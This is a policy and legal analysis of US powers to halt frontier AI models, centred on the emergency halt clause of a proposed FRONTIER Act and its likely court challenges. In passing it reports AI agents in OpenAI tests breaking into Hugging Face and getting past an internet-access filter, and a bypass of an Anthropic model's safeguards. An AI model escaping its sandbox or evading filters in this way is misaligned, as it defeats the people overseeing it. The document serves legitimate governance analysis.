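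Training alone would probably not qualify, because a model running in a closed laboratory has not yet injured any consumers. Internal use could qualify if the model was likely to break into other people's accounts. The FTC would still have to learn about the danger and present evidence to a judge. A company can appeal a final FTC order to a federal appeals court.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an inquiry can produce evidence for a case but cannot itself take a model out of use.

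The FTC is also more exposed to political pressure since the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president may fire commissioners at will. The next month, the commission proposed a policy statement warning that designing chatbots to pursue "ideological objectives" could break the law, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. An administration that disliked a model's politics could try to use consumer law against it.

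### Stopping a wholly American project

Each power applies differently when a US company is training a model or using one internally and no foreign person is involved. The last column of the table shows whether the government could likely use the power to stop the company in that case.

| Power | Trigger | What it can stop | Court review | Wholly domestic training or internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
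| Export controls | Export or release to a foreign person, with a security risk | Transfers of technology; access to a model only on a disputed reading | Narrow | No |
| IEEPA | Emergency with a largely foreign source, and a foreign interest in the property | Dealings with foreign countries and people, except in informational materials | Yes, with deference on the emergency | No |
| Defense Production Act | National defense need | Other work that competes with defense orders | Limited | Perhaps, by taking the computing |
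| Supply-chain technology rules | Link to a foreign adversary | Sale or use of the adversary's technology | Yes | No |
| Procurement exclusion | Risk to government systems | Government purchases and some use by contractors | Yes, though the law can limit it | No, unless contractors must cut off the company's computing |
| FTC Act | Deception or likely injury to consumers | Unlawful practices, sometimes including use of a model | Yes | Perhaps, if it threatens consumers |

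Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and the attack could still have happened without OpenAI violating the letter. OpenAI would have had to keep its foreign employees away from the models, but its American employees could have run the same test, from which the agents escaped.

The government could have asked OpenAI to cancel the test, and OpenAI might have agreed. Officials could have forced it to cancel only if a defense project required the same computers or a judge was willing to act on a likely consumer injury. They could not depend on either to stop a test that may be over in a few hours.

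### Whether existing powers are enough

Some officials think the June episode showed that the government already has the tools it needs. At the House hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau could limit a model's spread if they did not use the voluntary review in the June executive order. The letter worked within hours, and Anthropic fixed the reported bypass within three weeks. A White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of pleading with the company, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

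The threat may also have made formal orders less necessary. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners. CAISI did more safety tests, and OpenAI released the models more widely about two weeks later. A White House official insisted that OpenAI had not needed permission, but the company had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a similar request.

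This influence depends partly on companies preferring a deal to a lawsuit. Anthropic wanted its models back quickly, and a court case could have taken months. Legion sued, but its case ended within about two weeks, before a judge decided whether the department had the power it claimed. A company whose unreleased model had no foreign users would have a stronger case and less reason to settle.

Critics also object to the lack of rules. White House officials first said that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts told WIRED this might be impossible. The government then accepted a filter that stopped one technique more than 99 percent of the time. Another developer could not tell which standard would apply to its own model. Dean Ball, who was the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan and was about to join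 OpenAI, said the government's approval requirements changed constantly and were always secret.

**Selective enforcement.** The government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth, already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the June order. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, and Kessler told the House that it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. But the department did not publish that assessment, so outsiders cannot reliably tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment.

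The tool was also blunt. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, which had taken a useful model away from people defending computer networks. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies. An order that only required Anthropic to fix the bypass by a deadline, or to suspend the model's hacking-related features, would not have affected most customers.

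The case for relying on existing law is strongest for a commercial model with many foreign users, where even a legally doubtful letter from the government can force a quick shutdown. It is weak for an unreleased model used by an American team. A statute could cover both, and could also set the evidence the government needs to order a halt and the terms on which a company may put its model back into use.

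Liccardo's letter to Lutnick asked about these matters, including whether Anthropic had seen the facts behind the order and had a chance to fix the problem first. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin also signed the letter, and five weeks later they helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, which contains a clause that would displace improvised action like this.

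## Drafting an emergency halt power

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop an American company from training a model or using it internally, even if the model had no foreign users. The government cannot reliably do that today. The section takes up about 16 of the 74 pages of the bill before the US House of Representatives, and most of it is procedure.

### Who decides

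The Secretary would decide alone, after consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the post as "an at-will appointee with no budget". Someone in that position is unlikely to resist when the Secretary wants to issue an order, or to push for one when the Secretary doesn't want to.

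The rival AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to halt to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Homeland Security knows more about defending computer networks, but the office that tests frontier models is in Commerce.

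Under electricity law, the president must declare a grid security emergency before the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures (Federal Register, 2018). Because the president can dismiss the Energy Secretary, requiring both to act adds more publicity than independence.

Congress could require more approval for longer halt orders. The Secretary could issue a short provisional order alone, but a longer final order would need the written agreement of a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. A president could still dismiss an Under Secretary who refused, but doing so quietly would be hard.

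The bill should also address the possibility that the Secretary does nothing. An IVO's referral of an imminent risk only leads to "consideration" of an order, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that nothing obliges the Secretary to act. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within 72 hours and, if the answer is no, to send a copy to the congressional committees.

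### What the Secretary must find

To issue a final order, the Secretary must find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and give the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using them must come first. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any. A 180-day deadline for publishing them, like the one for the bill's main regulations, would fix this.

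A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination of imminent risk, with or without a technical assessment. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait.

As Cedar's faulty biology filter showed, the bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk could cover almost any risk that exists today. Federal mine-safety law has a better one. It defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it. Adapted to AI, the definition might read:

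> "Imminent catastrophic risk" means a catastrophic risk that could reasonably be expected to cause the harm, or make it impossible to prevent, before the developer can correct the fault.

If a skilled user needs a week to get past Cedar's filter and Cedar could repair it in two days, the risk would not be imminent. If the repair would take three months, the risk probably would be imminent. The words "make it impossible to prevent" matter most for open weights. Someone might need a year to build a pathogen with a downloaded model, but the download can be prevented only before the weights are released.

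The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Its damage threshold is much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the government would have to wait for an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, but would have to show a risk of an incident that would hurt more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, even if a model had already killed 12. A combined bill could allow a provisional order on either ground.

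### What an order can cover

An order can suspend or restrict all or part of a model's development, deployment or internal use. It can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, and it can depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. This allows much more precision than the June export controls on Anthropic had. For example, the Secretary could bar a developer from letting its model run code with internet access until it had installed a monitor outside the model's reach, but still allow customers to use the model for translation.

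Unless the order says otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned, compressed and merged ones. It covers derived models, meaning any model developed after the order is served and trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal workings. Without these rules, a developer could make a small change to a halted model and release it under a new name.

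The rule on derived models may be too broad. Developers often train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so an order about one model's biology filter could also stop work on a successor with a better filter. The Secretary should have to explain why a derived model poses the same danger.

In two other respects the power is too narrow:

- **Unfinished training runs.** Because the bill's definition of a frontier model is in the past tense, the Secretary might be unable to stop a training run before it passes the compute threshold.
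- **Stored weights.** The definition of catastrophic risk mentions a model's storage, but the power to issue orders does not. If thieves were about to steal the weights of a model that nobody was using, the Secretary would have no clear authority to make the developer move them offline.

Adding "planned or ongoing training" and "storage" to section 8 would cover both.

### One order by the calendar

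Suppose that on 1 March the Secretary serves Cedar with a provisional order suspending all internal use of a new model. The order takes effect at once. Cedar has 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the request to hold the hearing and decide. The table shows the latest day for each step, with 1 March as day 0.

| Step | Cedar asks on day 10 | Cedar asks on day 1 |
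|---|---|---|
| Congress gets a copy of the order | 3 | 3 |
| The Secretary decides after the hearing | 40 | 31 |
| The provisional order lapses, unless a final order replaces it | 45 | 38 |
| A final order issued on the day of the decision lapses, unless renewed | 130 | 121 |

A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If Cedar requests a hearing on day 10 and gets a decision on day 40, the seven days would end on day 47, so the order lapses on day 45. If it requests a hearing on day 1 and the decision again takes 30 days, the order lapses on day 38. If Cedar doesn't request a hearing within 10 days, the Secretary can then issue a final order.

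The Secretary does not benefit from delay. Once Cedar has requested a hearing, the Secretary must decide on the request before issuing a final order. If there is no decision by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another one for the same activity without materially different facts.

The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own order. An administrative law judge from another agency would be more independent. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In nuclear regulation, that phrase means roughly the suspicion police need for an arrest. That standard is reasonable for 45 days, but a final order should require proof that the danger is more likely than not.

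The Secretary must also give Cedar all the information behind the order. The bill makes no exception for classified material, so the Secretary would have to disclose intelligence to the company or not use it. Letting Cedar's lawyers with security clearances see the material would solve most of this problem.

Until the Secretary issues a final order, no court can review, block or delay the provisional order, except on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's structure or authority is unconstitutional. Before then, Cedar could not ask a judge to decide whether the Secretary had misread a test result. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, Cedar might never be able to ask.

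If Cedar had rented 100,000 chips for the model at $3 an hour each and could not use them for anything else, 45 idle days would cost it $324 million. The bill provides no compensation. Congress could let the federal district court in Washington, D.C. review the evidence after the hearing decision, while the order stays in force.

Once an order is final, that court has exclusive jurisdiction. It must set a schedule within 10 days of a case being filed but has no deadline to rule. Filing a case doesn't suspend the order, and the court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

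### How an order ends

Every order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order, in whole or in part, when those conditions are met or the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Cedar can apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

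A similar limit in electricity law has not kept emergency orders short. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary direct the temporary operation of the electricity system in an emergency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025) explains. In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open for 90 days, shortly before it was due to close. It renewed the order in August and November. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) finds that orders delaying the retirement of such plants depart from past practice and have a doubtful legal basis.

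Congress could allow two renewals, for a total of 270 days, and then require the Secretary to get a judge's approval for any further extension. By then the government would have had nine months to gather evidence.

### Penalties and compliance

The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer break it. That could include a cloud company that kept running the model. Anyone bound by the order who violates it could be fined up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

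Cedar's revenue averages about $11 million a day, so the maximum fine would take nearly all of it. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would lose about 9 percent of its daily revenue. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty, which is up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for anyone who willfully violates an order or directs someone else to.

The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, and the court must grant it if there is proof that someone has violated the order or is about to. During the provisional stage, a judge might therefore have to enforce an order without being allowed to decide whether it was lawful.

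The bill gives officials no specific way to check whether a company is obeying. Customers would notice if a public model was still running, but only employees might know about an internal one. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to verify compliance and require companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, and he wants the bill passed before this Congress ends.

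The FRONTIER Act should borrow the duties on shutdown ability and verification. It could also require developers to rehearse a shutdown once a year and, after a halt order, to have a named executive certify within 24 hours that the model had stopped. Inspectors could then check the certificate against logs of the programs running on the company's chips.

### The exclusivity clause

The bill would make section 8 the "exclusive means" for any federal agency or official, including the president, to limit a frontier developer's work on a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Another law could authorize such action only if it expressly referred to section 8. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so Congress would have to add one if it passed both bills.

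The clause is meant to prevent improvised orders, but whether it applies depends on the government's stated reason. An agency could say it was restricting a model because of espionage, or because of a catastrophic risk that was not yet imminent, and the clause does not clearly cover either reason. An agency with a weak case for an emergency would therefore have more freedom than one with a strong case. If Congress wants to stop agencies from getting around section 8, the clause should cover any restriction based on a frontier model's dangerous capabilities or behavior, except under powers that Congress lists by name.

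*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a runaway model would involve the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and perhaps the Pentagon, but the bill has no rules for coordinating them with Commerce. That gap could slow the response if, for example, the FBI traced an attack on a hospital network to a model that was still running at 2 am on a Sunday. The bill should let the FBI or the cybersecurity agency order the developer to disconnect such a model for up to 24 hours while the Secretary decides on a provisional order.

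### Emergency powers in other industries

Other regulators can already stop dangerous activity before holding a hearing. The last column shows the main way to challenge an order.

| Industry | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Air-safety emergency requiring immediate action | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Until the FAA lifts the order | Federal appeals court |
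| Nuclear plants | Public health, safety or interest requires immediate effect, or the violation is willful | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Until the NRC lifts or changes the order | NRC hearing, then appeals court |
| Mines | Danger of death or serious injury before anyone can correct it | Federal mine inspector | Until the danger is over | Independent commission, then appeals court |
| Securities trading | Public interest and protection of investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Up to 10 business days for one stock | SEC, then appeals court |
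| Frontier models (FRONTIER Act) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Department hearing; court only after a final order |

Safety orders in other industries can last much longer than 45 days. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and it stayed closed for about two years. In both cases regulators were familiar with the technology and could say fairly precisely what had to change. Commerce would often know much less about a frontier model, which is a reason for its orders to expire unless officials can justify them again.

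A mine inspector can clear a mine on the spot because the inspector is there and can see the danger. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a government evaluator based at the developer, with the power to pause one test or one agent for a few hours. Stopping a whole model should still require a senior official's decision.

The SEC's experience supports the bill's ban on repeated provisional orders. The agency once suspended trading in one company's stock for more than a year by issuing a series of 10-day orders. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts.

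### What stopping a model involves

A developer regularly saves a model's weights during training, so it can stop the run and later restart from the last saved copy. Stopping a model already in use means shutting down the copies that answer requests, including any hosted by cloud companies, and revoking the access of agents that run on it.

OpenAI did parts of this voluntarily in 2026. On 18 August it said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause applied to training, so customers could keep using the models already available. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

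On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said, AP reported, that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use includes browsing the web or running code. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

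OpenAI's wording would not be precise enough for a government order. "With tool-use" might apply to all three activities or only to inference, and OpenAI's "most capable models" might or might not include the Astra model that customers were already using. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to name the models and describe the restrictions would settle most of these questions.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It did not have to shut down its whole business to deal with a problem in one kind of test.

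These pauses show that a large developer can stop selected work and survive. They don't show how quickly a developer could obey an order it opposed, since both companies chose the timing and scope. The companies could also decide for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI had the September incident about three weeks after it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. An order could have required someone outside the company to check the new safeguards before the restart.

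An order that suspended all internal use would prevent the developer from testing a repair, because testing requires running the model. Every order should allow tests on computers with no outside connection and specify who may run them. If a few hours' delay is safe, the deadline should give customers such as hospitals time to switch to another system.

### What an order cannot undo

An order can stop the developer from distributing more copies of a model's weights, but it doesn't bind people who have already downloaded them unless they have notice of the order and are working with the developer. The Secretary could issue separate orders to other frontier developers, but not to thousands of individuals, and most of those individuals would be impossible to identify. Anyone who has stolen the weights is also unlikely to obey an order.

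Distillation creates the same difficulty. The automatic rule on derived models covers only models developed after the order is served. An outside company that had already trained a smaller model on the original's outputs could keep using that smaller model unless the Secretary also had authority over the company.

Turning off the original model also doesn't undo what it has already done. Instructions for a weapon remain in a user's files, and malicious software that an agent has installed on someone else's computer can keep running. The order should therefore require the developer to preserve its logs, hand over a list of the systems the model contacted, and help the owners of those systems find anything it left behind. Section 8 contains none of these duties.

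### The criticisms

Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known problems before a catastrophe is imminent. King considers it a strength that Commerce would intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent, because the verifiers would do the technical work until then. But developers could ignore the verifiers' advice. Letting the Secretary of Commerce order a specific repair by a deadline after finding a catastrophic risk, even if it is not imminent, would answer Fathom's concern without making it easier to shut down a model. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, would go further. According to Lau and colleagues, its roadmap calls for government authority to halt the release of models with catastrophic risks.

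The Secretary is also a political officer whose duties include promoting American business. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if they find no wrongdoing, an order stopping a large training run could affect Nvidia as well as the developer. Federal criminal law bars officials from decisions in which they, their spouse or their minor children have a financial interest, but it doesn't cover adult children's interests. Section 8 should require the Secretary to disclose close relatives' interests in the developer, its competitors and its main suppliers, and to hand the decision to someone else if there is a conflict.

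An administration could use the power against a company it disliked. The bill's written findings, hearings and expiry dates make that harder than it was under the June export controls, but a retaliatory order could still stand for its first 45 days. The exception for constitutional claims may not help, because it covers challenges to section 8 and the Secretary's authority, not a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech. Congress should let a court hear that claim immediately.

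The bill requires a report to the congressional committees at least every six months on the orders issued, but not on cases where the Secretary considered an order and decided against it. Including those cases would help the committees compare how the Secretary treats different companies. If Commerce stopped one developer's model and ignored an IVO's referral about a similar one, the committees should see both decisions.

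**Secrecy.** The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions, but need not publish provisional orders or refusals to lift an order. Nothing in section 8 stops the developer from announcing an order, though a company negotiating with the Secretary may prefer to keep quiet. If a notice within three days named the company, the model and the suspended activity, customers and other developers would learn that the government had used the power, and the notice would reveal little to an attacker. Some other details should stay secret, since describing a flaw could help someone exploit it.

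## Making a halt power hold up in court

A company that loses hundreds of millions of dollars to a halt order will probably sue. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would send the case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The company's lawyers could argue that Congress had no power to pass the law, that the Secretary of Commerce misread it, that the procedure was unfair, that the order censored speech, or that the government owes the company money. No court has ruled on an order like this for an AI model, so the best guides are cases about mines, banks, films and encryption software.

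### Power over a model that never leaves the laboratory

Congress would rely on its constitutional power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which covers local activity that substantially affects a national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because homegrown supplies could affect interstate trade. A training run that uses chips and electricity worth hundreds of millions of dollars has a much stronger connection to commerce, even if the developer never sells the model.

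The bill's definition of a foundation model covers less than Congress's commerce power allows. It includes a model only if someone has "made available or used" it in interstate or foreign commerce, which may exclude a model still in training. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court explained that Congress signals its intent to use its full commerce power with the words "affecting commerce", while "in commerce" is narrower. The definition should therefore cover any model whose development or use is in or affects interstate or foreign commerce.

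Congress should also add findings to the FRONTIER Act, which has none, about the national market for chips, cloud computing and AI models. When the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it noted as one weakness that Congress had made no findings about the ban's connection to commerce.

### What the Secretary may read into the statute

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general provision of the Clean Air Act to move the country's power generation away from coal. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of AI licensing, concludes that Congress would have to pass a new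 law before an agency could run a licensing system.

Section 8 should survive this challenge because it explicitly authorizes the Secretary to suspend a model's development, deployment and internal use. The doctrine poses a greater risk to an official who stretches another part of the bill, for example by using the minimum requirements for frameworks to impose an approval requirement.

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to find the best reading of an unclear statute themselves. For the 40 years before that, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading. If Cedar argued that its faulty biology filter posed no "imminent" risk, the judge would not have to defer to the Secretary's reading of that word.

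Judges still defer to agencies on technical facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court said that judges should be most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges would probably defer to a finding that Cedar's model can help design a pathogen if the department's own testers had produced the evidence. A Secretary who had skipped the technical assessment would have a weak claim to deference.

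*Loper Bright* also lets Congress expressly authorize an agency to define a term, but Section 8 gives the Secretary no such authority. The statute should define "imminent", because the term is so important, and let the Secretary define technical terms such as "derived model" by regulation. Drafters should also correct the definition of a frontier developer, which refers to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A company fighting a halt would raise the mistake in court, though a judge would probably disregard it.

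### How much Congress can leave to others

Congress cannot delegate its lawmaking power, but it can let an agency fill in the details of a policy that Congress has set. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), voting 6–3 to uphold the charges that fund phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. The majority found that Congress had given the Federal Communications Commission a clear policy and limits. The Court has struck down laws for delegating too much to the executive branch in only two cases, both in 1935.

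A challenge to section 8 on this ground looks weak. The bill sets numerical thresholds for the harm, lists the kinds of conduct that count, and makes each order expire. Those provisions should stay in the statute, because the three dissenters' argument for stricter limits would be more persuasive if Congress let the Secretary halt any "unsafe" model.

*Consumers' Research* also approved the commission's use of a private company to run the program, because the commission kept the final say. An IVO can likewise advise the Secretary. But if Congress let an IVO's adverse opinion automatically delay a release, a private body would be stopping a product, so the Under Secretary should be able to lift any such delay at once.

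### Acting first and hearing later

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, an immigration case, the Supreme Court restated the rule that notice must give people a reasonable time to respond. In an emergency, the government can act first, as long as a prompt hearing follows.

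The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Congress had let inspectors stop surface coal mining immediately when they found an imminent danger to the public. A mine operator could ask the Interior Department for temporary relief, and the department had to answer within five days. The Court upheld the procedure, although it knew that inspectors would sometimes be wrong.

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed bank regulators to suspend a bank president who was under criminal indictment and make him wait up to 90 days for a decision. But in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), it ruled for a horse trainer whom New York had suspended for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The state could suspend him before a hearing, but its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

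| Law | What officials could stop | Time for a decision after the company or person asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface mining (*Hodel*) | A dangerous mine | 5 days for temporary relief | Upheld |
| Banking (*Mallen*) | An indicted banker's work | 30 days for a hearing, then 60 for a decision | Upheld |
| Horse racing (*Barchi*) | A trainer's work | No deadline for a hearing, then 30 days for a decision | Struck down as applied |
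| FRONTIER Act | Work on a frontier model | 30 days for both | Untested |

Judges weigh such procedures with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They consider what the person could lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the government needs. Cedar could lose $7.2 million a day on idle chips. The government would be trying to prevent mass deaths, which would justify an immediate order if the evidence were good. The two sides would therefore disagree mostly about how likely a mistake is.

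The 45-day limit compares well with the 90 days in *Mallen*. But a grand jury had already indicted the banker in that case, which gave the Court some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. A provisional order under section 8 needs only the Secretary's own preliminary determination. Congress could reduce the risk of error by requiring an IVO or a career technical official to certify within 72 hours that the evidence supports the order. Without that certification, the order would lapse.

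Temporary relief is also slower than it was for the mine operators. Cedar could ask the Secretary to rescind the order on the day it arrived, but the Secretary would have 14 days to answer. Requiring a decision within five days, from someone who had not worked on the order, would match the procedure in *Hodel*.

Section 8 is flawed because a provisional order could lapse without any court having reviewed it. Due process does not always require a judge at the start, and *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) allows the same agency to investigate a case and decide it, but section 8 does not guarantee court review at any stage of a provisional order.

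The bill's exception for constitutional claims resembles the rule in *Axon v. FTC* (2023), which let companies challenge an agency's structure without waiting for its proceedings to end. But the exception may not cover a claim that an order punished a company for its speech.

In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a CIA employee dismissed after he told the agency he was gay, the Court said that a law barring every court from hearing a constitutional claim would raise a serious constitutional question. It then read the statute to allow such claims. A judge might read section 8 the same way, but the drafters should not count on it. The bill should allow any constitutional claim to be brought immediately and let a court review a provisional order for legal error even after the order expires.

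A person must also have a legal interest at stake before due process applies. A retitled version of Mark and Scher's paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, advises the government to define when a developer acquires that interest in a model. This matters most for licensing, because an applicant may have only a hope of approval. If the Secretary halts an existing model, the company already owns it and has paid for the computers, so its claim to a fair procedure is much stronger.

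### Fines, prison and juries

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud. The Seventh Amendment gave him a right to a jury because the claim resembled a common-law suit and the fine was meant to punish.

The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem. The Attorney General would have to sue to collect a fine for violating an order, and the company could ask for a jury to decide whether it had disobeyed. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the judge could then set the amount. If Congress added fines for careless IVOs, it should send those through the courts as well.

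The criminal penalty for willful violations is more vulnerable because it covers provisional orders as well as final ones. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld convictions for selling beef above wartime price limits, even though the defendants could not contest the limits at their trial, only in a separate court that Congress had provided. Section 8 likewise gives companies a separate chance to challenge a final order, then bars them from reopening it in an enforcement case.

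Defendants may not have that separate chance to contest a provisional order. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Court held that the government could not convict people of returning after deportation if they had never had a meaningful opportunity to contest the deportation order. An engineer prosecuted for keeping Cedar's model running on day 20 could make a similar argument. The bill should let defendants challenge a provisional order at trial unless they could have challenged it in court earlier.

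### Who may hold the power after Slaughter

Congress usually guarded against a president misusing a power like this by giving it to an independent commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had let Congress protect Federal Trade Commission (FTC) members from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove at will officials who exercise his executive power. Making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies, as the FTC does, counted as executive power, and ordering a company to stop a training run almost certainly would too.

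The Federal Reserve remains an exception, though accounts differ on how far the exception extends. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court upheld protection for the Fed's governors in *Trump v. Cook* because of the Fed's distinct history. Ballotpedia describes a 5–4 decision that kept an injunction in place while Governor Lisa Cook's lawsuit continued. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the ruling narrow and says it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. On any of these accounts, a new AI agency would have trouble using the Fed's history to justify the same protection for itself.

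Congress could still create a commission, but the president could dismiss its members. The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that remain, including Senate confirmation, quorum requirements, and supermajority votes. If renewing a halt is meant to take four votes on a five-member AI commission, the statute should specify that number rather than four-fifths of the sitting members. Otherwise a president could fire two dissenting members and let the remaining three renew the halt alone.

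Those rules could also prevent the commission from acting. A president who opposed regulation could block renewal by dismissing two members, and the Senate could block it by refusing to confirm replacements. One official should therefore be able to issue the first 45-day order, and the commission should decide only whether a longer halt is necessary.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants the executive to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) prevents one chamber, or both chambers acting without the president, from canceling an executive decision, so an override would require a bill that the president signs or that Congress passes over his veto. An automatic expiry date is a more reliable limit because it requires no further legislation.

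### Weights, training and outputs as speech

The First Amendment protects a good deal of computer code, but courts have not settled whether it protects an AI model. A halt order could affect the code that trains the model, the weights that training produces, and the model's answers, each of which has a different claim to protection.

Training code has the strongest precedents for protection as speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without an export license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that his source code was expression because cryptographers used it to communicate ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, so it is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code was protected but said that judges must also consider what the code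 does.

Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which are enormous lists of numbers that even specialists can barely interpret. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the *Bernstein* court refused to protect it, but the panel left that question open. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue against such protection for weights.

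Model weights have a reasonable claim to some protection as speech. Researchers publish them so that others can study and change them, much as Bernstein wanted to share his program. Even if weights count as speech, a court would still look at why the government wanted to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did.

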